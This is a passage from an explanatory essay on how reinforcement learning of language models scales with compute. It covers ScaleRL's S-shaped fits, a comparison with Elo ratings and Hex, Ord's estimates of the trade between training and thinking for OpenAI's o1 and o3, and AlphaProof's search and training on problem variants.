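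With the standard settings, the fit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. The model has made a tenth of its total gain when (C_mid/C)^B is 9 and nine tenths when it is 1/9, so going from one to the other takes 81^(1/B), or about ten, times as much compute. At 25,000 GPU-hours, about ten times C_mid, the model would have made about 99% of the gain possible from this training.

Repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about ±0.02 for A.

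Khatri and colleagues also fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and the second 50,000 closely followed its prediction. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 1.0, but the run levelled off near 0.65. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours changed the power law's prediction to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve predicted 0.645 with or without those hours.

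These forecasts were easier than they may seem, because the curves had already begun to flatten. According to the fitted coefficients, the longest run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours. The forecasts for the shorter runs used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to predict the next 8,000, and the standard run had made about 90% of its gain by the end of the first 8,000. The forecasts show that a curve that has begun to flatten continues to do so in a regular way, but not that the plateau could have been predicted from the steep part of the curve.

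### What changed the plateau and what changed the speed

The clearest evidence of a ceiling set by the training recipe comes from a change in numerical precision. One program generates the answers and another updates the model, and rounding errors give the same token slightly different probabilities in the two programs. Training weights each token by the ratio of these probabilities, so the errors distort the updates. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs, the fitted plateau, A, rose from 0.52 to 0.61. They kept the model's size and the problems the same, so neither explains the difference.

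The loss function also affected A. With DAPO, a popular loss, a token can stop contributing to the update once its probability ratio passes a threshold. Moving this threshold first raised A and then lowered it. Two newer losses, CISPO and GSPO, gave a much higher A than DAPO. CISPO limits the weight of each token but lets every token contribute, while GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer.

Other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached its plateau. The most important was having the updating program send each new version of the model to the generating program immediately, even partway through an answer, so that neither program waits long for the other. Loss averaging and reward scaling made less difference. Khatri and colleagues also list the selection of training problems among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in their comparison, dropping problems that the model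 already solved at least 90% of the time also raised the plateau, A.

They then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. A stayed within the margin of error in every run. Going back to DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but left A about the same. Even removing the 32-bit calculation made little difference to the 8B model, although the calculation still helped a larger one. The gains in A from the separate choices therefore can't be added together. Several of the choices probably prevent the same kind of instability, so removing one does little harm while the others remain.

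The early comparisons are also less certain than the later ones. Many lasted only about 4,000 GPU-hours because the weaker recipes broke down if training continued. The original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers reached the length limit. For such a recipe, A is an extrapolation to a level of compute that training could not reach without breaking down.

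Three larger changes raised the plateau even with the full recipe:

| Run | A | B | C_mid, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 8B model, 2,048 answers per step instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| 8B model, 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

With larger batches or longer answers, the 8B model needed more than four times as much compute to make half its gain. A developer who compared the settings in short runs would have chosen the ones with the lower plateau, as could have happened with some of KataGo's methods. The 0.035 increase is less than twice the margin of error, but other tests support it for batch size. With small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early, even while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept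 rising.

Allowing longer answers may raise the plateau by giving the model more test-time compute, like a larger search in a game, which has little to do with learning. If a problem takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, a model with a limit of 14,000 will probably fail however long it trains. A higher limit also changes the kind of training the model gets.

### The link to Elo

If A = 1 and R₀ = 0, the formula becomes

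R = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B) = C^B / (C^B + C_mid^B)

which has the same form as the Elo prediction, g_i / (g_i + g_j). The model takes the place of a player with strength C^B, and the problems take the place of an opponent with the fixed strength C_mid^B. In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, the strength of the best agents grew as a power of compute. If a language model's strength grew in the same way, its pass rate would trace exactly this S-shaped curve. The flattening near the top would then come only from the bounded score, and the odds of success, R/(1 − R), would keep growing.

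The language-model formula introduces an A below 1. With A = 0.61, the odds of success can never exceed 0.61/0.39, or about 1.56 to 1, so the model's Elo rating would level off 78 points above that of the problems. The larger model's A of 0.71 corresponds to 156 points. A power law for strength has no such limit, but a single game-playing network does. For example, if a Hex network stops improving at 200 points above a fixed opponent, its expected score against that opponent will never exceed 0.76.

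The comparison with a game is imperfect because 1,000 problems are more like 1,000 opponents than one. The value of A alone does not show whether the model has a moderate chance of solving every problem, or always solves some and never solves the others. R₀ has no counterpart in the Elo formula, because it reflects what the model could do before reinforcement learning began.

B measures something different from the exponents found in games, which were about 1.28 in Hex and 0.55 in Connect Four and Pentago. The game exponents describe how the best agent improves when developers can choose a larger network at each compute budget, while B describes how one model approaches its own plateau. Read as an Elo slope, the standard run's B of 1.92 would mean 768 points for every tenfold increase in compute, more than in any of these games, but B can be high because the plateau is close. B also depends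 on the mix of problems. If some problems become solvable early in training and others much later, the average pass rate rises more gradually than the pass rate on any one of them.

Even within language models, B does not give the rate of improvement by itself. Cheng and colleagues write the slope of the curve against the logarithm of compute as

(A − R₀) · B · q · (1 − q)

where q is the fraction of the total gain that the model has already made. A model with a large B but little left to gain can improve more slowly than one with a small B and a distant plateau.

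### Single runs and the frontier

The ScaleRL curve for the 8B model follows one fixed model, so it corresponds to a single training run in Hex, not to the frontier. Finding a language-model frontier requires comparing models of different sizes.

Khatri and colleagues provide initial evidence on the effect of model size with the larger model in the table, Llama 4 Scout. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. It surpassed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the compute for reinforcement learning. This resembles the point on a Hex chart where a small network has levelled off and a larger one passes it.

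Two models are not enough to measure a frontier, and these two differ in design as well as size. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for pretraining, which benefits a large language model before reinforcement learning begins. In Hex, training compute included everything since random play, so a large network had to make up for using more compute per game. If the horizontal axis included pretraining compute, the larger language model would overtake the smaller one later, or possibly not at all within the range of the experiment.

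A wider range of sizes comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from 0.5B to 72B, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. Their measure is the failure rate, L = 1 − R. For a model with N parameters, they fitted

log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

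k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

where E(N) sets the height of each line and k(N) its slope. The slope increases with size but approaches a limit, K_max. For base models, they found K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion, so a model with 13.1 billion parameters has half the maximum slope.

The table gives the average results of three runs at six of the sizes. The third column converts the pass rate into an Elo rating, treating the problem set as an opponent rated zero. The last column follows from the fitted slopes.

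| Parameters | Pass rate after training | Rating against the problems | Fall in failure rate with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6% | −484 | 1% |
| 3B | 14% | −313 | 6% |
| 7B | 29% | −160 | 10% |
| 14B | 39% | −74 | 15% |
| 32B | 51% | +4 | 20% |
| 72B | 56% | +45 | 23% |

Doubling model size from 7B to 14B added 86 points, while the slightly larger step from 32B to 72B added only 41. The slowdown at larger sizes is therefore not just a result of measuring progress with a bounded score. It may still depend on the length of the runs, because each lasted only about 100 training steps and the largest models could have been further from their plateaus than the smaller ones.

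At equal compute, larger models usually had lower failure rates from the start, again because their pretraining was not counted. But the 32B model led the 72B model at first, because it could complete more training steps with the same compute. Tan and colleagues could predict the 72B model's slope from those of the smaller models. The same formula fitted four Llama 3 models, from 1B to 70B, although these reached lower pass rates than Qwen models of similar size.

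Unlike the ScaleRL curve, this formula has no plateau below a perfect score, so with enough compute the failure rate would approach zero, but very slowly. The 72B model would need about 430 times the compute to halve its failure rate, and even an infinitely large model would need about 170 times. A developer could run out of money long before reaching any asymptote, which is close to Ord's argument about cost.

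However, Tan and colleagues found that a formula with a plateau also fits their results well:

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α + λ(N) / (1 + (D/D₀)^β)

D is the number of training problems, and the constants are fitted separately from those above. L∞ is the failure rate that would remain for any model, however large, so it corresponds to a task ceiling. The next term is the part of the failure rate due to limited model size, which corresponds to a model ceiling. The last term is the part that training can remove, and it follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as ScaleRL. When fitted to the first 30% of each run, the formula closely predicted the rest. The same experiments are therefore compatible with both steady improvement towards a perfect score and a plateau below it.

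Tan and colleagues ordered the training problems from easy to hard, so the shape of each curve reflects increasing difficulty as well as increasing compute.

They also tested whether a model stops improving when it runs out of new problems. With the total amount of training fixed, they gave 7B models smaller sets of problems and repeated them more often. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but with 100 the models began to overfit, improving on the training problems while getting worse on new ones. A limited supply of problems can therefore cause a plateau, but only after many repetitions. The Go networks in Jang's project reached such a limit when they trained on a fixed set of positions.

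### Flattening or steady growth

Most developers stop well before a plateau is visible, and then the choice of formula matters a great deal. Cheng and colleagues tested this directly. They trained a 14B model from the Qwen3 family on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained another copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. To the scores from the first 200 steps, they fitted the ScaleRL formula, which they call log-sigmoid, and a simpler log-linear one:

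R = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref)

With this formula, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points to the score. C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score, R₀. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas often gave almost the same curve.

Cheng and colleagues then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while those of the model trained on both kinds of problem began to level off and fell increasingly below it, including on mathematics tests. Since both runs started from the same model, its size alone can't explain why one leveled off sooner. The one that did had also learned faster, solving 46% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at step 200, when the other solved 33%.

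The straight line must also fail at some point, because at its fitted rate the faster model's score on AIME 2024 would pass 100% after roughly 280 times more compute. The good fit to the mathematics-only run therefore shows that the run had not begun to saturate by step 350, but not when it would. Cheng and colleagues also derive both formulas as approximations to a simplified model of training. Either can be accurate over a limited stretch of training, so a close fit there is weak evidence for what happens later.

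An unfinished run gives little information about its plateau, as the fitted values of A show. For the mathematics-only model, A on MATH500 was 1.000, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. For the other model, the same scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, gave an A of 0.485 when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they counted training steps. They warn that such values do not establish long-run ceilings. Their forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics, whereas the main ScaleRL forecasts concern new problems from the same collection as the training problems.

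Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid estimating A for this reason. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, they argue that the ceiling can't be identified reliably unless a run reaches saturation, so they fit straight lines to their shorter runs. An unfinished run can still give a stable estimate if its curve has flattened enough. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the S-shaped formula to the cumulative share of problems a language model has solved during training. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the fitted asymptote by only 1.6%. This measure is smoother than a pass rate because a problem solved once stays in the total even if the model later fails it.

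Companies have published newer curves from much larger models, but without estimates of where the curves would level off. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model's pass rate on its training problems and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts both rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Scores on new problems also rose smoothly. Cheng and colleagues saw the same kind of linear rise in both of their runs before one of them flattened.

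In October 2026, Xiaomi published a curve for programming instead of mathematics. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports the scores of two mixture-of-experts models, Pro and Flash, on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about three billion tokens. Pro, which uses 42 billion parameters for each token, improved from 58.4% to 72.6% during reinforcement learning that cost $2.6 million. Flash, which uses 15 billion, improved from 48.7% to 65.7% for $0.9 million. Both scores rose steadily as spending increased.

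Flash gained more percentage points than Pro for about a third of the cost. This is partly because the score is bounded and Pro started nearer the top, but the larger model might also have been closer to its limit. On the Elo scale, Flash gained about 122 points and Pro about 110.

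## OpenAI's reasoning models: more training against longer thinking

A language model can score higher on mathematics problems if it gets more reinforcement learning or if, once trained, it writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI has published curves for both, so we can estimate how much extra reasoning would match the gain from a given increase in training. Jones estimated the same trade-off between training and search in Hex and got a very different result.

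### The o1 and o3 curves

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) has two charts of o1's pass rate on AIME, a 15-question contest for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. One plots it against training compute and the other against the compute used for thinking. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and in both charts the points lie close to a rising straight line. The finished o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one answer per problem, while GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%.

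OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. Ord found a later version with relative amounts marked, which confirms that each chart covers about a hundredfold range.

When OpenAI (2025) introduced o3, the successor to o1, it reported increasing both training compute and the amount of reasoning by another order of magnitude. A chart in the launch video covers three orders of magnitude of training for o1 and a fourth for o3. The pass rate rises from about 26% to 88% over that range. Epoch AI argues that the chart almost certainly counts only reinforcement learning compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%. If that figure included pretraining, the model would probably have solved almost nothing.

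OpenAI also tested these models on past contests from Codeforces, a programming website that gives its users Elo ratings. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports these results:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 1,258 |
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1 with further reinforcement learning on programming | 1,807 |
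| The same model, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| The same model, with the full procedure for choosing among its programs | 2,214 |
| o3, early version | 2,724 |

The further training added 134 points, and choosing among many programs added another 407. OpenAI does not give the compute for either step, so these gains don't show how much test-time compute would match a given amount of training compute. But o3 scored much higher without the hand-designed selection procedure. It often wrote a slow, simple program to check the output of a faster one, so it did some of the checking within a single answer.

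The results on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, are similar. The specialised version of o1 scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow, and 362 when OpenAI allowed 10,000. The threshold for a gold medal was about 360. A later version of o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions. OpenAI generated 1,024 attempts per problem and submitted the 50 longest. Here, switching to a better-trained model raised the score more than allowing 200 times as many submissions did, although each of the newer model's attempts may have used more compute.

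### Ten times the training for three times the thinking

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a post from October 2025, Ord pointed out that the training line for o1 rises about half as steeply as the thinking line. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute took the pass rate from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in thinking took it from about 20% to 80%. At the slower rate, reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times the compute to go from 20% to 80%. The o3 chart is roughly consistent with this estimate, showing a rise of 62 percentage points over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Ord found a slope similar to o1's thinking line when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 thought for longer on another version of AIME, and when several OpenAI models did so on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1.

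Reinforcement learning compute thus has to grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking compute for the same gain. For example, using ten times as much compute for training improves performance about as much as using three times as much for thinking.

Another tenfold increase at the rate in the o3 chart would take the score from 88% to about 103%, so the odds of a correct answer are a better unit than percentages. Ord's ratio still holds well in odds. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, while going from 33% to 66% multiplies them by about 4, the square root of 16.

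In Elo terms, these changes are about 240 points for each tenfold increase in thinking and 120 for each tenfold increase in training. The training figure is lower than the 510 points in Hex and 220 in Connect Four, but the slopes are not directly comparable, because AIME problems vary so widely in difficulty that a model can become much stronger while its results change on only a few problems at a time. The ratio between the two o1 slopes is more reliable, because both curves come from the same contest.

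Ord also compared finished models and found that o3 matched o1 on AIME with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third as many on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence, because Ord assumes that GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement learning without citing a figure. Reinforcement learning alone might also produce less than a threefold saving in thinking, because comparisons between models include the effects of every other improvement, such as better pretraining.

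The o1 training curve may not isolate the effect of training. OpenAI does not report how many tokens the model used at each point on it. If the chains of reasoning became longer during training, some of the gain came from longer thinking. Jones avoided this problem by first rating every Hex agent with the same 64-node search, then varying the search separately.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Anthropic model that Ord assumes was its base. Ord extended the reasoning model's trend line back to the length of the earlier model's answers. The gap between the line and the earlier model's performance at that length is the gain from better reasoning in the same number of tokens. The rest of the gain comes from chains of reasoning up to about 30 times as long.

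| Test | Gain at the same length, in percentage points | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had credited about half the improvement to training, by testing Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking turned off. Ord's shares for training are lower partly because, even with thinking off, the model still wrote about twice as much as its predecessor. Neither method fully separates the causes. The earlier model had not learned to use such long chains of thought productively, so the gain from longer thinking also depended on reinforcement learning. Ord's division is most useful for estimating costs, because it shows how much of the improvement a developer has to pay for every time someone uses the model.

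### Why Hex gives a different rate

In Hex, an agent with ten times the training needed about one fifteenth of the search for the same performance, whereas OpenAI's models still need about one third of the thinking after ten times the reinforcement learning. This smaller saving can't be a general property of reinforcement learning, because the Hex agents also learned through it.

The Hex figure includes all training from random play, while the o1 and o3 curves leave out pretraining. Ord gives a hypothetical example where reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute. Total training compute then rises by only 9%, and if this replaces two thirds of the thinking, training replaces thinking at a far better rate than in Hex. The advantage shrinks as reinforcement learning makes up more of the total. Counting pretraining can therefore reverse the comparison with Hex for early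 reasoning models, but not for a model whose training is mostly reinforcement learning.

The two studies also differ in whether model size can change along the curve. Jones measured the lowest combinations of training and search compute at which any Hex snapshot reached a given rating, so an agent with more training could also be a larger network. The o1 curve probably follows one model through training. If that model was nearing its performance limit, further training would reduce the thinking needed for a given score by less than it would across a series of increasingly large models.

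The cost of each attempt may matter as well. A game on a 9×9 Hex board lasts at most 81 moves, and the search before each move has a fixed number of nodes. A language model can write longer answers as it trains, so each training step becomes more expensive. In a discussion of the post, Ord worked through a rough example in which the length of an answer grows in proportion to the number of training steps, n. The total compute then follows

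C ∝ n²

and a hundredfold increase in compute pays for only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of n, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with answers of fixed length. Without this effect, tenfold reinforcement learning would be worth about tenfold thinking, which is much closer to the Hex result. The calculation depends on answers continuing to lengthen at the same rate, and OpenAI has not published the lengths needed to check it for o1.

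The training goals also differ. AlphaZero trains its network to predict the result of a search, so the network learns to replace search. Verifiable-reward RL rewards a correct answer however long the reasoning was, so it can make a model better at using a long chain of reasoning without making it much better at answering briefly. Jones's agents were also tiny, and their largest training runs used about 10^17 operations. Epoch AI estimates about 6 × 10^23 for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's. The Hex rate might not hold over such a difference in scale even if the tasks were more alike.

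### From Hex to a generation of GPT

Ord uses the Hex result to estimate how much more reinforcement learning compute would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, Ord assumes that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, so matching one generation would take about 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

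But Jones's own rate gives 15², or 225, instead of 1,000. Squaring this to double the orders of magnitude gives about 50,000, one twentieth of Ord's estimate. A factor of 50,000 would still be far too expensive in the near future, but the difference shows how quickly a small change in the exchange rate grows when Ord extends the rate over several orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's figures, from Villalobos and Atkinson, vary much more. The last column of the table below assumes a constant rate across the whole range of each trade.

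| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Inference worth ten times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times | 5 times | 4 times |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 40 times | 40 times | 10 times |
| Removing parts of the network | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times | 28 times |
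| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 100 times |

Ord's figure of 1,000 lies within the spread of these rates. Ord's earlier essay for Forethought gives a wider range, in which 100 times the pretraining has the same effect as 100 to 10,000 times the inference, with 1,000 as the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. With that range, the estimate for matching a GPT generation would be 10,000 to 100 million times the reinforcement learning.

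Most of the trades also reach their limit before training compute has changed by a factor of 100. Only repeated attempts cover that range, and only when answers are easy to check, such as programs that a computer can test. The table omits chain-of-thought reasoning, the technique behind o1, because Villalobos and Atkinson could not quantify it. They published their estimates in July 2023, more than a year before o1 appeared.

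In a newer estimate from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond. The paper describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but those token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. This is close to the factor of 15 in Hex, though the match may be accidental. The comparison counts tokens, and smaller models use less compute per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, the factor of 14 in tokens is about 4.5 in inference compute. The models also have different designs and release dates, and their training compute isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

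Jones's Hex agents had no pretraining, so the Hex result can't support a distinction between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Ord nevertheless uses it to estimate the value of pretraining, then uses the o1 curve to conclude that reinforcement learning is much less efficient. Taken as a direct measurement of reinforcement learning, the Hex result would make ten times the training worth 15 times the thinking, not three.

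### Higher limits and shifted curves

Ord wrote the post partly in response to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Josh You of Epoch AI. By Ord's account, Hendrycks had argued that reinforcement learning makes models much better with the same number of tokens. Josh You had argued that the increase in tokens happened only once and that further gains would come from more training.

A commenter on the post objected that an exchange rate leaves out the main purpose of training, which is to raise the level at which longer thinking stops helping. The commenter argued that GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both think for a long time, so GPT-4 could not catch up by thinking even longer. The commenter also asked whether the pretrained version of xAI's Grok 4 could match the finished model just by using 100 times more inference.

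Ord agreed that reinforcement learning lets models make use of longer thinking, and said that most of its benefit comes from this. The two disagreed about whether customers would pay for longer thinking. The commenter expected people to pay much more for models that could complete longer tasks, but Ord doubted that ordinary users who spend about a dollar a day could pay for a thousandfold increase. Ord also conceded that the post's remark about reinforcement learning nearing its effective limit sounded stronger than intended.

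Ruiloba Portilla's data are consistent with the objection. Scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a scientific programming test. On tau2-bench, a test of tool use, the smaller model gained more per token. No single exchange rate between training compute and tokens fits both tests, and neither result isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

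Another commenter, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, questioned Ord's explanation for the shallow slope. Ord had connected it to the small amount of information that reinforcement learning gets from each unit of compute. Suppose reinforcement learning always needs k times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same thing. If performance under pretraining is f(log C), performance under reinforcement learning is

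f(log C − log k)

which is the same curve moved sideways. Its slope is lower only if k grows during training. Ord accepted that the explanation was not quite the right shape, and offered the calculation about longer answers as a better one. Jacob expected reinforcement learning to need 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining. Ord's estimate implies three times as many, and using Jones's rate in Ord's calculation gives about 2.4.

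Even at Ord's rate, a developer would have good reason to continue with reinforcement learning. Under Epoch AI's rule for dividing compute between training and use, the developer would put one third of its compute after pretraining into reinforcement learning and the rest into running the model. The share for training in Hex is higher, at 54%.

### The forecast a year later

In the October 2025 post, Ord predicted that developers could cheaply increase reinforcement learning by about another factor of ten. In the November version, Ord allowed for 10 or 100. The reasoning is mostly arithmetic. If r is the ratio of reinforcement-learning compute to pretraining compute, ten times more reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by

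(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute from ten times more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 20%, Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 times |
| 100%, Grok 4 according to xAI's launch chart | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Epoch AI had made a similar forecast earlier in 2025. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3, a pace that would reach the largest total training budgets within about a year. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year. At Ord's rate, a fourfold increase improves performance about as much as doubling the amount of thinking, so this growth would add roughly 70 Elo points a year on AIME-like problems, compared with about 360 a year for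 tenfold growth every four months.

The arithmetic assumes a constant rate, which better methods could change. Khatri and colleagues raised both the speed of learning and the plateau without enlarging their model. Epoch AI also considered the risk that a shortage of suitable problems would stall progress before the cost did.

Models continued to improve in 2026. Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models generally scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually use more tokens before their scores levelled off. This means longer thinking was not the only source of progress. Better pretraining, better data and more reinforcement learning could all have caused these gains, so the trend doesn't show whether Ord's rate was wrong.

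The cost of longer thinking has also fallen. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, falls by a median factor of about 73 a year. The estimate varies greatly with the score chosen, but even a much slower decline would soon offset a threefold increase in thinking. Reinforcement learning may have contributed to the falling cost, since a better-trained model can reach the same score with fewer tokens.

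Developers still rarely report how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's $2.6 million run shows that reinforcement learning could still produce a useful gain at a modest price in 2026, but Ord's forecast concerned companies that were already spending about as much on it as on pretraining. Meta's rising curves for Muse Spark don't show whether he was right either, because he expected a steady rise on a logarithmic axis, where each further step takes ten times as much compute as the last.

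Few published results separate the possible causes. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) notes that existing systems often change the training data, post-training, model size and inference compute together. A direct test would be to save copies of one model throughout reinforcement learning and measure each copy's performance under several limits on reasoning length. With pretraining held constant, the results would give an exchange rate between training and thinking, like the one in Hex. They would also show whether more training raises the level at which longer thinking stops helping. AI companies already have models they could use for this.

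## Formal proof and chess: cases between games and language

AlphaZero and OpenAI's reasoning models differ in almost every part of their training, so a direct comparison can't show which difference matters. Several systems combine features of both. They include language models that learn chess or set their own problems, and a theorem prover that uses an AlphaZero-style search.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how it finds proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. A Lean proof is usually a series of tactics, short commands that simplify a goal, split it up or apply a known theorem. A tactic corresponds to a move, the list of unproved goals to a position, and Lean's checker to the rules of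 the game, but there is no opponent.

AlphaProof's network is a transformer with 3 billion parameters. It reads the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. If that estimate is T, the search gives the position a value of

Q = 0.99^(T−1)

so a goal that needs one more tactic is worth 1, and a goal that needs fifty is worth 0.61. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the proof must complete all of them. The search then favors the part that looks hardest, and the longest branch determines the value of the whole. This works much like the opponent's turn in a game. A good move has to survive every reply, and a good split has to leave every part provable.

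AlphaProof starts reinforcement learning with a pretrained network, unlike AlphaZero, which starts with random parameters. A random network would have to produce valid Lean commands by chance. AlphaProof's network first learned to predict text from about 50 passes over 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs.

AlphaProof also needs a supply of problems. Self-play can generate chess games from one starting position, but no single statement leads to all of mathematics. Few problems existed in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. On a test of 50 olympiad problems, the first translation was correct 60% of the time. Wrong translations were still useful because AlphaProof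 could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip), more than the 80,000 used for AlphaProof's reinforcement learning.

A scheduler set how often AlphaProof attempted each problem. In the settings Hubert and colleagues list, new problems and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time got full weight. Problems it had repeatedly failed to solve got a tenth of that weight, and those it had proved twelve times in a row got a thousandth. The search began with 250 simulations and grew by 17% for each recent failure on the same problem, up to 16,000. AlphaProof thus spent most of its time on problems near the limit of its ability, much as a self-play agent faces an opponent of its own strength.

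AlphaProof's network learned only from completed proofs and disproofs, so it learned nothing from problems it never solved. Standard verifiable-reward RL has the same limitation, whereas AlphaZero learns from every position, even in games it loses.

### More training, more search and variants of one problem

AlphaProof's results on new problems improved throughout its 80,000 TPU-days of reinforcement learning. By the end, it had proved or disproved most of its training statements. Hubert and colleagues saved copies of the network at different stages of training and tested each one with different amounts of search. The final copy solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 simulations, a level that earlier copies could not reach even with far more search. Training therefore reduced the search needed for a given result and raised the best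 result achieved within the tested range of search. The same kind of test could separate the effects of training from those of thinking in OpenAI's models.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof can continue learning after its main training. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the target together. The network learns nothing from a failed search on the target, but proofs of easier variants can teach it techniques the target requires.

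The table shows the share of problems solved on three tests. The first contains high-school competition problems, and the Putnam is a contest for undergraduates. The IMO set leaves out geometry.

| Average compute per problem | Method | High-school competitions | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
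| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues present training on variants as a way to solve problems that search alone cannot. However, the largest training budget in the table is 1,000 times the largest search budget. On the IMO problems, increasing search from two minutes to 12 hours added about 30 Elo points, measured against the problem set, per tenfold increase in compute. Going from there to 500 TPU-days of training on variants added about 34 points per tenfold increase. The corresponding rates on the Putnam problems were 35 and 39. Training on variants thus continued the earlier trend at almost the same rate. The gains from search would probably have slowed eventually, as they did in Hex, so training on variants may well have raised the limit. Confirming this would require running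 search alone for 500 TPU-days per problem.

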